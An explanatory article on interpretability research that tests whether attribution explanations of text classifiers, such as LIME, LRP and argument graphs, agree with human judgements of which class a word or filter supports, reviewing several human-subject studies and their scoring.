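# Testing whether model explanations agree with human judgements of which class a word or feature supports

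## What it means to say that a word or feature supports a class

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one label, or class, from a fixed list. The classes might be business, sports and science for news articles, or positive and negative for restaurant reviews. Classifiers like these learn from labelled examples, so no programmer writes down why a particular article is labelled business. Explanation methods try to recover the reasons afterwards. Many of them produce a list of words, each with a sign showing whether it counts for or against a class. For example, "profit" might count for business and "club" against it.

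Researchers test a statement that a word supports a class by showing people the word and asking which class it goes with. Agreement is the share of answers that match the explanation. Most of the direct studies date from 2019 to 2022 and used neural networks that are tiny by today's standards, but explanations of large language models still rely on the idea that a word can count for or against an output. That idea has an exact meaning, which differs a little from what most people would guess.

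### Scores, weights and signs

Most neural classifiers end in the same way. The earlier parts of the network turn the text into a list of numbers, the feature values, and the final layer computes one score per class from that list. If $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_{ic}$ is the weight that connects it to class $c$, the score of class $c$ is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_i w_{ic}\,x_i$$

where $b_c$ is a constant for the class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

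$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

In the simplest classifier, the features are words, and $x_i$ is the number of times word $i$ occurs. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) still uses such linear models as a transparent reference for checking whether a language model's explanations point to real evidence in a text.

Suppose we use a linear classifier to assign the invented headline "Club shares up on record profit" to one of three classes. The words "up" and "on" have zero weight for every class, and the classifier's constant terms are zero. Each of the other four words occurs once, so its contribution to a class is its weight for that class.

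| Word | Business | Sports | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| shares | +2.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| profit | +1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| club | −0.5 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| record | +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Score | 3.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Probability | 81% | 18% | 1% |

A feature supports a class when its contribution, weight times value, is positive, and attacks the class when the contribution is negative. Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, took the terms "support" and "attack" from computational argumentation, a branch of AI that models a debate as a network of claims for and against one another. Other papers use "evidence" and "counter-evidence" to mean much the same thing. In this example, the classifier picks business. The words "shares" and "profit" support business and attack the other two classes, "club" supports sports and attacks the rest, and "record"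 supports all three.

### Why the sign of a single weight can mislead

Deleting "record" from the headline lowers the business score from 3.5 to 3.0, as the word's positive weight implies, but raises the probability of business from 81% to 92%. This happens because the word had added 0.5 to the business score and 1.5 to the score of the main rival class, and softmax probabilities depend on the differences between scores.

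The sign of any single weight is partly arbitrary, because adding the same number to all of a word's weights doesn't change the classifier's probabilities. For example, subtracting 1 from all three weights for "record" makes them −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. This lowers every class score by the same amount on any text that contains the word. In the softmax formula, the numerator and each term of the denominator are multiplied by $e^{-1}$ for each occurrence, and this factor cancels. The original and new classifiers therefore give identical probabilities on every text, even though "record" supports business in the original and counts against it in the new one.

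Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed how far this can go. They took a standard image classifier and added to every class score the same quantity, ten times the summed activity in the top left corner of a late layer. The outputs did not change at all. Heatmaps computed from the raw scores, which had marked the soccer ball or the dog, swung to the top left corner. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) makes the same point about gradients in general: anyone can give the gradients of the class scores an arbitrary pattern without touching the loss. Nor does training remove a shared offset by itself, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities. (A penalty on large weights does shrink it.)

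Even in a model that nobody has sabotaged, a feature can have a positive weight for one class and still support another. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) reports an internal feature of a restaurant-review classifier with a weight of 0.209 for the positive class and 0.385 for the negative class. Someone who looked only at the first weight would conclude that the feature supports "positive", but each unit of it adds 0.176 more to the negative score than to the positive one, so the model used it as evidence for "negative".

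The difference between a feature's weights for two classes stays the same when a shared offset is added to both. *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach* sets out an equivalent way statisticians write this kind of model, which takes one class as the reference and keeps only each class's difference from it. In the headline, "record" has a difference of −1.0 for business against sports and 0 for business against science. "Club" has a difference of −2.5 for business against sports and +0.5 for business against science, so whether it supports business depends on which class business is compared with.

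When there are many classes, an explanation method needs a rule for combining the alternatives. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, re-ran an earlier method that takes a feature's contribution to the target class and subtracts its contributions to the other classes, each weighted by how strongly that class competes. For "record" and business this gives about −0.97, because sports is nearly the only competitor. In one experiment, they selected bird photographs where the classifier gave a second species a substantial probability, kept the regions that an explanation marked as favouring this runner-up, and blurred the rest. Before blurring, the runner-up's share of the probability, counting only the top two species, was 0.29. It rose to 0.46 when the regions were chosen from the runner-up's score alone, and to 0.76 when the weighted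 contributions to other classes were subtracted. This large gap suggests that explanations built on one class's score often mark what the rival classes have in common.

Large language models have the same final step, with each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as a class. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains a model's mistake by dividing up the difference between the wrong token's score and the score of a token that would have made the answer right. Anything that affects both scores equally drops out of the explanation. The method requires a suitable alternative token, and under the paper's strict criteria a clean pair existed for only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. The explanation also depends on which alternative is chosen. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares a language model's internal state after "hot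 dog" with its state after "cold dog". Subtracting one state from the other gives either food words or animal words, depending on the order.

Tests with people can avoid this problem by asking which class a word supports most, rather than whether it supports a particular class, such as business. That question is well defined for the model even where the other is not, because adding the same amount to all of a feature's weights never changes which class has the largest weight. The first question is also close to the one participants answer when they choose a class from a list.

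### Signed contributions from less simple models

In a linear classifier, the weights directly give the contribution of each word or feature. Most classifiers have several layers between the words and the final scores, so an attribution method has to compute the signed contributions. Two such methods recur in this literature.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains a classifier's prediction using only the classifier's inputs and outputs. LIME represents the text as a row of ones, one per distinct word, and makes many variants by switching randomly chosen words to zero, which deletes them. It runs the classifier on each variant and records the probability of the class in question. It then fits a linear model to these probabilities, using only a handful of words and counting variants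 closer to the original text more heavily. The weights of this linear model are the explanation. A positive weight means that the class tends to be more probable when the word is present. With more than two classes, LIME repeats the fit for each one. The weights depend somewhat on which variants were randomly generated. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

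Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, does need access to the network's insides. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, designed it for images, and Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, applied it to text classifiers. The procedure starts from the score of one class, before softmax, and passes that score backwards one layer at a time. Each unit divides the amount it has received among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed on the way forward:

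$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the relevance that the rule redistributes from unit $k$, and $z_{jk}$ is the contribution of unit $j$ to unit $k$, essentially weight times value. In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by numbers near zero. Apart from the effect of this constant, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the words add up to the class score. A word with negative relevance is evidence against the class. In a linear model, the rule returns weight times value.

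The two methods disagree about "record" in the invented headline. LRP, starting from the business score of 3.5, returns the values in the table's business column, which are 2.0, 1.5, −0.5, and +0.5 for "record". LIME gives "record" a negative weight for business because it works with probabilities, and deleting the word makes business more probable whichever of the other words remain. Neither result is an error, since LRP explains the business score in isolation while LIME explains business in competition with the other classes. A reader who sees only "supports" or "attacks" cannot tell which is meant. If LRP starts instead from the business score minus the sports score, it gives "record" −1.0, which agrees in sign with LIME.

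A further weakness of LRP is that its scores can depend on the order of multiplication in transformers, the architecture of current language models, which multiply computed values together. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, an LRP rule that splits relevance equally between factors assigns them 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the same rule assigns 12, 6 and 6. The function is identical in both cases, and setting any one input to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0. The small text classifiers in the human studies do not multiply computed values together, so this objection does not apply to them.

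### Filters and word clouds

Those small classifiers were mostly convolutional neural networks. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) describes the design in four steps. The network first replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers that places words of similar use near each other. Filters then slide along the text, each covering two, three or four words at a time and computing how strongly those words match a pattern learned in training. For each filter, the network keeps only the highest value found in the text. These maximum values are the features that go into the last part of the network, which in the simplest version is a single final layer of the kind described above.

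The networks are small enough to inspect in full. Albini and colleagues' news classifier had 20 filters and four classes, and it classified about 90% of test articles correctly. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used 30 filters. Filters in these networks output zero in place of any negative value, so the sign of a filter's contribution to a class score depends only on its weight for that class.

A filter has no name, and readers can't interpret its raw parameters, so researchers draw a word cloud. They run the network over training texts, record the phrase that gives the filter its highest value in each text, and print the collected phrases in one picture. One filter in *FIND* produced "love love", "love my" and "loves his", so most people would guess that it detects affection or praise. Larger type in that study meant a higher filter value, but Albini and colleagues say their type size reflects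 how many texts a phrase came from. Two clouds that look alike may therefore show different information.

A word cloud is also a summary, and sometimes no single class fits it, because one filter can respond to several unrelated patterns. Word clouds suit convolutional networks particularly well because a filter's maximum value can always be traced to one phrase. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tried them on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a running state. The researchers needed two clouds per feature, one for words that raise its value and one for words that lower it, and concluded that these might not describe the features accurately.

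### Three links that people can judge

Filters sit between words and classes, so an explanation can link a word to a class, a word to an internal feature such as a filter, or that feature to a class. Each link becomes a different question for a participant: Does "profit" go with business? Does "profit" fit the phrases in this cloud? Does this cloud go with business?

A word's link to a filter and the filter's link to a class can have different signs. Suppose a filter picks out the phrase "record profit" with a value of 1.2, of which "profit" contributes +1.6 and "record" −0.4. If the filter's weight for business is +1.5, it adds 1.8 to the business score, and the LRP rule assigns +2.4 of that to "profit" and −0.6 to "record". Suppose the same filter's weight for sports is −1.5. "Record" attacks the filter and the filter attacks sports, so "record" supports sports by 0.6 through this filter.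 A word may also feed several filters at once, and its link to the class is the sum over all of them. A person can therefore judge correctly that a word does not fit a cloud and still know little about how the word affects the final score.

*Deep Argumentative Explanations* describes experiments in which people answer questions about these links, which are shown separately on the screen. The opening view colours each word of the article by its total effect on the predicted class, green for support and red for attack. Clicking on a word cloud changes the colours to show each word's effect on that one filter. The softmax problem affects only the links that end in a class. Filters do not compete with each other for a share of probability, so whether a word raises or lowers a filter can be determined without comparing that filter with others.

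### Plausibility and faithfulness

Two terms describe what a good result on such questions might show. Their current use is largely due to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who asked researchers in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* to distinguish between the different things they want from an explanation.

Plausibility is how well an explanation fits what people find reasonable. "The classifier chose business because of the word 'profit'" is a plausible explanation, and people can judge that without seeing the classifier.

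Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. An explanation can be more or less faithful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives one formal definition, which requires the explanation's scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the model or its input.

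## Asking people to choose the class or the word

The most direct way to test a support relation is to show someone a feature, list the classes, and ask which one it goes with. Albini and colleagues did this in *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, and also tested whether people could match words and phrases to filters. The study is small and nobody seems to have repeated it, but the paper gives its selection rules in enough detail for a reader to work out what a score like "over 97%" is a percentage of.

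### From a network to a graph of arguments

The method turns a single prediction into a graph. The researcher first chooses which parts of the network to include. For the news classifier, Albini and colleagues chose three levels: the 150 word positions of the input, the 20 filters, and the class with the highest predicted probability. The graph leaves out the other classes, so the explanation of an article classified as business has a node for business but none for sports.

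LRP then labels the links. It passes the score of the predicted class $o$ back to the filters. Filter $j$ supports the class if its relevance, $R_{j \leftarrow o}$, is positive and attacks it if negative. A separate pass starts from each filter's value, $a_j$, and divides it among the words. The sign of $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ determines whether word $i$ supports or attacks filter $j$. A word that influences three filters appears in the graph three times, once under each, because it may support one and attack another.

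Every node in the graph is an "argument", and the method gives each one a strength. The strength of a filter is $|R_{j \leftarrow o}|$. The strength of a word under that filter is

$$\sigma_{ij} = \left| R_{i \leftarrow j}\,\frac{R_{j \leftarrow o}}{a_j} \right|$$

where the fraction converts relevance for the filter into relevance for the class. For the invented "record profit" filter from the previous section, the strength of "profit" is 1.6 × 1.8 / 1.2 = 2.4, and the strength of "record" is 0.6. Subtracting the attacker from the supporter gives 1.8, which is the strength of the filter itself. Albini and colleagues designed the strengths to have this property: at each level, an argument is as strong as its supporters combined, less its attackers.

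The last step is to display the graph. One example in the paper has 73 arguments, far too many to read as a diagram, so the reader sees the article, a row of word clouds representing the filters, and the predicted class. Green arrows show support and red arrows show attack. Larger clouds mean stronger filters. Clicking on a word in the article shows which filters it influences.

### Who took part, and how the researchers chose the material

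The participants were 72 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About 96% had no experience with language technology, and fewer than 12% said they had any expertise in machine learning, neural networks or explanation methods.

The articles came from AG-News, a collection of news stories in four classes: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Albini and colleagues had also trained a network on film reviews, but they did not use the reviews here because having only two classes makes the task easier. They also did not use a dataset on criminal reoffending, because judging it takes expertise.

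They used only articles for which the network gave its chosen class a probability above 0.95. They reasoned that when people find the explanation of an uncertain prediction implausible, nobody can tell whether the explanation or the network is at fault. The rule excludes the paper's example article, which the network labelled Business with a probability of 0.6497.

Two more definitions determine what people saw and which answers were right. An article strongly activates a filter if the filter's value is above the 90th percentile of its values on 1,000 random training articles, and weakly activates it if the value is below the 1st percentile. A filter strongly supports a class if its strength is in the top 20% of the arguments associated with that class.

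The top 20% of 20 filters is four, so on any one article at most four filters can strongly support a given class, and at most 16 can strongly support any class. At least four filters therefore have no right answer in a task where people match a filter to a class.

A filter can also strongly support more than one class. Participants had to choose the class that they associated *best* with what they saw, but the score counts any strongly supported class as right, so some questions may have had two right answers. The shared offsets described in the previous section also affect the ranking. An offset that changes none of the network's probabilities can still move a filter into the top 20% for a class.

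### Five tasks on two kinds of link

| Task | What participants saw | Options | Right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud to class | The word cloud of one filter | The classes | A class that the filter strongly supports | Over 97% |
| Matching phrase | The word cloud of a strongly activated filter | Four phrases | The phrase that gave the filter its value | 65.5% |
| Class from evidence | The strongest supporter and attacker of the predicted class, without the article | The classes | The correct class of the article | Over 80% |
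| Phrase to class | A phrase picked out by a strongly activated filter, without its word cloud | The classes | A class that the phrase strongly supports | Over 96% |
| Word choice | A phrase and the word cloud of the filter that picked it out | Two words from the phrase | The word that supports the filter | 85% |

Albini and colleagues treat the cloud-to-class, matching-phrase and class-from-evidence tasks as tests of comprehensibility, meaning whether people can understand the parts of the explanation and how they work together. They treat the phrase-to-class and word-choice tasks as tests of alignment with human judgement, meaning whether the method computes the same supports that people would name themselves.

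I would not lean on that grouping, one might say, since the cloud-to-class and phrase-to-class tasks are nearly the same test.

Both tasks concern the link from a filter to a class, and they have the same options, the same rule for a right answer and almost the same score. They differ only in how they represent the filter, one by a word cloud of many phrases and the other by a single phrase, so either result could be reported under either name.

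The matching-phrase task produced by far the lowest score, 65.5%, although its wrong options should have been easy to reject. They came from articles that activated the filter weakly, below the 1st percentile, while the right phrase came from an article above the 90th. Albini and colleagues regard the score as good because guessing would give 25% and the task is hard for people without experience in language technology. But participants who could nearly always name a class for a cloud often could not say which phrase would activate the filter strongly. A reader can match a cloud full of company news to Business without working out the pattern behind it, so a high cloud-to-class score is weak evidence that people understand the filter.

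In the class-from-evidence task, participants first saw one supporter and one attacker and named the class they would predict. The researchers then added the next strongest pairs one at a time, up to four of each. The score of over 80% is for the first pair alone.

All of these percentages are shares of answers, not of people. If each of the 72 participants had given one answer, the result could not be 65.5%, because 47 right answers would be 65.3% and 48 would be 66.7%. People presumably answered several questions each, and answers from the same person are not independent. The network also had only 20 filters, so the cloud-to-class result describes at most 20 word clouds, however many people looked at them.

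Participants also rated whole explanations. Each saw an article with its predicted class and three explanations: a plain graph of the class probabilities, the argument graph, and the output of either LIME or SHAP, another widely used attribution method. They answered "No", "Somewhat" or "Yes" to whether each explanation was easy to understand, gave insight into the network, inspired trust and looked appealing. The argument graph scored higher on insight than LIME (p < 0.004) and SHAP (p < 0.006), and higher than both on looks. It inspired more trust than SHAP (p < 0.002) but not significantly more than LIME (p = 0.32). These ratings measure how much people liked the explanations, and participants could give them without judging any individual link.

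### One trial of each alignment task

The examples below are invented, but they follow the paper's description. A phrase-to-class trial might look like this:

> quarterly earnings rose
>
> Which class do you associate best with this phrase?
>
> ○ World  ○ Sports  ○ Business  ○ Sci/Tech

To build it, the researchers take an article that the network has correctly labelled Business with a probability of, say, 98%. They find a filter that the article strongly activates and copy out the phrase that gave the filter its value. Suppose this filter ranks second among the 20 for Business and fourth for World. "Business" and "World" are then both right answers, and "Sports" and "Sci/Tech" are wrong. The participant judges only a three-word phrase, but the ranking belongs to the filter, which also responds to many other phrases.

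A word-choice trial adds the word cloud. With the "record profit" filter, it could look like this:

> Word cloud: profit rose, earnings jumped, higher profit, revenue rose, profits climbed
>
> Phrase: record profit
>
> Which word fits best with the phrases in the cloud?
>
> ○ record  ○ profit

The right answer is "profit", because it adds 1.6 to the filter's value while "record" subtracts 0.4. Someone who thinks of record earnings and chooses "record" is wrong, even if the association is sensible. A participant could also get this trial right just by noticing that "profit" is printed in the cloud.

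The options are always the filter's strongest supporter and strongest attacker, so a phrase in which every word supports the filter cannot be used in a trial. The phrase must also have activated the filter strongly, so its supporting words outweigh its attacking words by a good margin. The attacker may therefore be a word with only slightly negative relevance, such as a stray preposition, while the supporter contributes most of the filter's value. This choice is easier than one between two words of similar strength and opposite sign.

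### What participants did not have to judge

The class tasks don't measure whether people agree with weak supports. For any class, at least 16 of the 20 filters fall outside the top 20%, but many of them can still have arrows in the graph. Readers of the explanation see these arrows too, and may agree with them much less often than with the strongest ones.

Attacks on a class received even less attention, and no task asked people which class a cloud or phrase counts *against*. Attackers of the predicted class appeared only in the class-from-evidence task, always next to a supporter, so a participant could ignore them and still name the right class. In the word-choice task, the attacker was the wrong option, so picking "profit" over "record" shows only that the participant thinks "profit" fits better. To learn whether people see "record" as evidence against the filter, researchers would have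 to offer answers such as "fits", "makes no difference" and "counts against".

The phrase tasks also left out wrong predictions, since the phrases came only from articles that the network had classified correctly. The study therefore did not test the explanations that a user would need to find out why a classifier made a mistake.

The tests with people used only the news classifier, not the paper's other networks. For an image classifier, Albini and colleagues built graphs that contain supports but no attacks, including one with 1,472,224 arguments for a single picture. For the data on reoffending, they added "critical support", a link whose removal would switch off the unit above it. Both kinds of graph came with pictures or charts for lay readers.

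### Later work on arguments, concepts and sparse autoencoders

The human study seems never to have appeared in a journal or conference proceedings. The nearest formal publication is *Argflow* (Dejl, He and colleagues, 2021), which presents a software toolkit and has all four of the original researchers as co-authors. Its poster refers readers to the 2020 preprint for a fuller account of the method.

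Two of the four later studied support and attack again, this time in images. Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, explain a prediction as a debate between two software agents, one arguing for the predicted class and the other for the runner-up. An attack on the prediction is therefore tied to a named rival class, which the 2020 graphs lacked. The agents can also disagree about whether a link is a support or an attack. In the paper's illustration, pineapple on the pizza counts against a restaurant for one agent and in its favour for the other.

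Kori and colleagues also tried the method on bad classifiers, which the 2020 study had avoided. One network sorted animal faces with 95% accuracy, but its accuracy was 39% when they trained it on partly scrambled labels and 31% with untrained random weights. However, they used only automatic measures, such as how often the debate led to the classifier's own output and how often the agents ended in agreement. They did not ask people whether a feature looked like a support or an attack.

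Recent studies with human participants mostly concern concepts in images, and test whether people can recognise a concept rather than which class it supports. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 users answered 18 questions each. They chose another image to go with a set, picked the odd one out of five images, or named the concept in a word or two. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and could select up to three of five candidate explanations, or none.

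These tasks are similar to the matching-phrase task, but *ConEx* improves on it by taking all five candidates from the same class, so recognising only the general topic doesn't help a participant. In the 2020 task, the four phrases could come from articles on different topics, so knowing the topic of the cloud may have been enough to find the right one.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) comes closer to testing the link between a concept and a class. Volunteers rated, from 1 to 5, whether there was a clear causal relationship between an explanation and the prediction. But agreeing that a given class follows from a concept is easier than picking that class from a list, because the question already names the class.

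For text, the closest modern counterpart to a filter is a feature from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a language model's internal values from a large set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Each feature may represent a concept that people can understand. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) applied the technique to a language model trained on AG-News, with the same four classes as the 2020 study. Their autoencoder had 6,144 features, with eight active for each token.

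Their tool links features to classes by counting. For example, a feature ranks high for Sports if the model labels most of the texts that activate it as Sports. This differs from support in the 2020 study's sense, because a feature could turn up in many sports articles without adding anything to the sports score. Five doctoral students each explored the features for half an hour, with questions such as which ones correlate with the Sports label. They liked the rankings but found some features impossible to interpret. The pilot was open-ended, with no forced choice or agreement score.

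The pilot also revealed an obstacle to repeating the phrase-to-class task on a current model. A convolutional filter's value for a phrase depends only on the words in that phrase, but a sparse-autoencoder feature's value also depends on the surrounding text. Kerrigan and colleagues found that a feature may respond differently when a user copies a snippet out of an article and tests it alone. Participants who see only the snippet may miss part of what activated the feature, but showing them the whole article would make it hard to know which part they were judging.

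Other researchers have evaluated concepts without human participants. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, also extracted concepts from models trained on AG-News, among other datasets. They argue that human ratings are not reproducible and that ratings by language models depend too much on the prompt. They instead collect the sentences that activate a concept and use a separate language model to compute how similar those sentences are in meaning. To test a concept's influence, they switch it off and measure how much the class probabilities change. They report this both over all sentences and over only those that activate the concept, since a rare concept can have a large effect where it occurs but a tiny effect on average.

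Neither measure replaces the question the 2020 participants answered. Sentences can be very similar without suggesting any class. The influence measures give the size of a change but not its direction, so they cannot distinguish a concept that supports the predicted class from one that counts against it.

Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, do test the direction of a link, but the link is between a feature and a concept, not a class. They match the features of image models to concepts that people have already annotated, then use pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute to check whether the matched feature goes up or down as it should. The human judgements are about what an image contains.

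*ConSim* (2025) uses signed links between concepts and classes, with an automated predictor in place of the human participant. The predictor receives a few typical words for each concept and, for each class, a list of the concepts that support it. In one example with ten occupations, two concepts support "dentist". The typical words of the first are "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", which are easy to match to the class. Those of the second are "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". Few people would choose "dentist" from the ten occupations after seeing these words, although the explanation marks both concepts with a plus sign.

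## Asking people to guess the class from the explanation's evidence

Albini and colleagues' class-from-evidence task mixed reasons for and against the predicted class. A related test shows people only the words that an explanation gives as reasons *for* the prediction and asks which class the text belongs to. The right answer is the class the model predicted, even if the model was wrong. The test treats the explanation as a justification, so if the listed words are good reasons for "business", someone who sees only those words should answer "business".

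Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ran the main study of this kind in 2019, as the second of three tasks. They compared nine ways of choosing the words, two of them random, and deliberately included many wrong predictions.

### Three fragments from a hidden text

One classifier labelled Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. The other labelled abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, as computer science, mathematics or physics. The researchers left out abstracts that belonged to more than one class. Both classifiers were convolutional networks with 150 filters and an extra hidden layer before the final one. Their F1 scores, which balance false alarms against missed cases, were 0.90 on the Amazon reviews and 0.94 on the arXiv abstracts.

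For each dataset, the researchers chose 100 texts for which the classifier gave its predicted class a probability above 0.9. The classifier had labelled 50 of them correctly and 50 incorrectly. Each method supplied its top three fragments for every text, which made 900 questions per dataset. Three Mechanical Turk workers answered each Amazon question, and one person answered each arXiv question. The arXiv questions require some knowledge of the subjects, so the researchers recruited students and graduates in computer science, mathematics, physics and engineering. Across all three tasks, 367 people took part for Amazon and 121 for arXiv.

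Four of the methods select single words: random choice, LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT, which resembles LRP but passes back the difference between the network's output and its output for a blank input. The other five select phrases, mostly of two to four words. Three of these are phrase versions of random choice, LRP and DeepLIFT, and the researchers devised the remaining two:

- Grad-CAM-Text multiplies each filter's value by how fast the class score rises with that value. It credits the result to the words in the filter's phrase and selects the phrases with the most credit.
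- The decision-tree method trains a tree of yes-or-no questions to imitate the last part of the network. It lists the phrases that decided the text's path through the tree, provided that their filters correlate most strongly with the predicted class.

The paper's appendix includes the evidence for a review of a hip-hop compilation, whose buyer complains that the listed songs are missing from the CD. The dataset labels the review positive, but the classifier called it negative. These are the leading fragments from seven of the methods, separated by slashes:

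| Method | Evidence for "negative" |
|---|---|
| Random words | . / get / hip |
| Random phrases | the CD! I / the CD / needs to get the |
| LIME | not / bought / 3 |
| LRP, words | it / bought / . |
| LRP, phrases | ! I bought it / : THe songs listed / was looking for . |
| Grad-CAM-Text | n't even on the / not what I was / hits Volume 3 : |
| Decision trees | n't even on the / CD! I |

Someone who sees LIME's list will probably guess "negative" because of the word "not". LRP's single words, one of which is a full stop, give a participant almost no basis for a guess.

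### How the scoring works

Participants chose a class and said whether they were confident, or chose "no preference". A match with the predicted class earned the method 1 point if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not. A mismatch cost it the same amounts, and "no preference" scored 0. If $m$ stands for the share of answers that match and $w$ for the share that name another class, the average score is

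$$\text{score} = (m_{\text{confident}} - w_{\text{confident}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(m_{\text{unconfident}} - w_{\text{unconfident}})$$

Converting this score into a percentage of right answers requires knowing how confident people were. A score of 0.69 means that at least 69% of answers were right, because no answer can add more than one point. But all of them could have been right if 38% were confident. A score of 0.13 could mean that anywhere from 13% to 75% were right. Someone who picks a class at random would average zero on the two-class reviews and less than zero on the three-class abstracts.

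| Method | Amazon, all | Amazon, model right | Amazon, model wrong | arXiv, all | arXiv, model right | arXiv, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | .06 | .10 | .02 | .07 | .09 | .04 |
| Random phrases | .12 | .13 | .12 | .29 | .32 | .25 |
| LIME (words) | .69 | .74 | .64 | .70 | .75 | .64 |
| LRP, words | .13 | .26 | −.01 | .26 | .36 | .16 |
| LRP, phrases | .26 | .45 | .08 | .44 | .49 | .39 |
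| DeepLIFT, words | .21 | .37 | .04 | .26 | .35 | .16 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | .23 | .47 | −.01 | .38 | .47 | .28 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | .65 | .64 | .66 | .53 | .65 | .41 |
| Decision trees | .64 | .68 | .59 | .51 | .69 | .32 |

LIME had the highest overall score on both datasets. On Amazon, its lead over Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees was not statistically significant, but on arXiv it scored significantly higher than every other method.

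Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think LIME did well because it looks for words whose removal makes the predicted class much less probable. In an accurate classifier, such words are usually related to that class in meaning. It may also have mattered that LIME uses probabilities while LRP uses scores, since LRP can rank a word first even if it raises every class's score. But this difference can't be the whole reason, because Grad-CAM-Text also starts from a single class's score and was not far behind LIME on Amazon.

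### Why phrases beat single words

LRP and DeepLIFT did better with phrases than with words on both datasets. The researchers think this is because a phrase carries more information than a word. For example, "not" could come from praise or a complaint, but "not what I wanted" is clearly a complaint. They recommend always showing the words chosen by LRP and DeepLIFT with their context.

Part of the gain may come from showing more text, since three phrases of two to four words contain six to twelve words instead of three. On arXiv, switching from random words to random phrases raised the score by 0.22, more than LRP (0.18) or DeepLIFT (0.12) gained. Random phrases even scored slightly higher than the words LRP and DeepLIFT chose. Abstracts are full of technical terms, so almost any few phrases may reveal the subject. Amazon's product reviews are less dense, and there random choice gained only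 0.06 while LRP gained 0.13, so LRP's phrases probably did add something beyond their length.

The choice of fragments still mattered more than the amount of text. LIME outscored every phrase method while showing three single words. The decision trees often had fewer than three phrases to show, averaging 2.00 per explanation on Amazon and 1.77 on arXiv. Nobody tested a phrase version of LIME, so it is unclear whether context would have raised its score further.

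### How far participants agreed with each other

Three workers answered each Amazon question, so the researchers could check whether different people drew the same conclusion from the same fragments. They used Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement between pairs of raters, $P$, with the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if they agree no more often than chance predicts. It was 0.371 for the choice between positive, negative and no preference, and 0.274 when the confidence levels counted as separate answers. If the three choices were equally common, a kappa of 0.371 would mean two workers gave the same answer 58% of the time, which is fairly low for a question about whether a review is positive. But this kappa covers the whole task, including the random fragments, where people had little reason to agree,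 so a separate kappa for LIME would probably have been higher.

There is no such figure for arXiv, because only one person answered each question. A method's score on the misclassified abstracts is based on 50 answers, so a few unusual participants could have changed it noticeably.

### When the evidence leads people to the wrong class

LIME scored 0.64 on the misclassified texts in both datasets, so at least 64% of the answers named the class that the classifier had wrongly chosen. A participant who worked out the true class from the fragments would have lowered LIME's score.

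Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni count this as success because a convincing explanation of an error can help developers understand a model's weakness and write new training examples to fix it. Including errors also makes the test more informative. A method can score well on correctly classified texts by picking words typical of the true topic, even if the classifier didn't use them, but on errors those words suggest the true class instead of the predicted one. On Amazon, DeepLIFT's phrases scored 0.47 when the classifier was right and −0.01 when it was wrong, so on the errors they led people to the predicted class no more often than away from it. Albini and colleagues' phrase-to-class task used only correctly classified articles, so it could not have revealed such a difference.

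The same result is worrying if people use the explanation to decide whether to trust the prediction. LIME's evidence looked nearly as convincing for wrong predictions as for right ones, and Grad-CAM-Text's evidence on Amazon looked slightly more convincing for wrong predictions. A user who saw only these fragments would have had little chance of noticing the mistakes.

I'd be careful about calling all of these participants misled, though.

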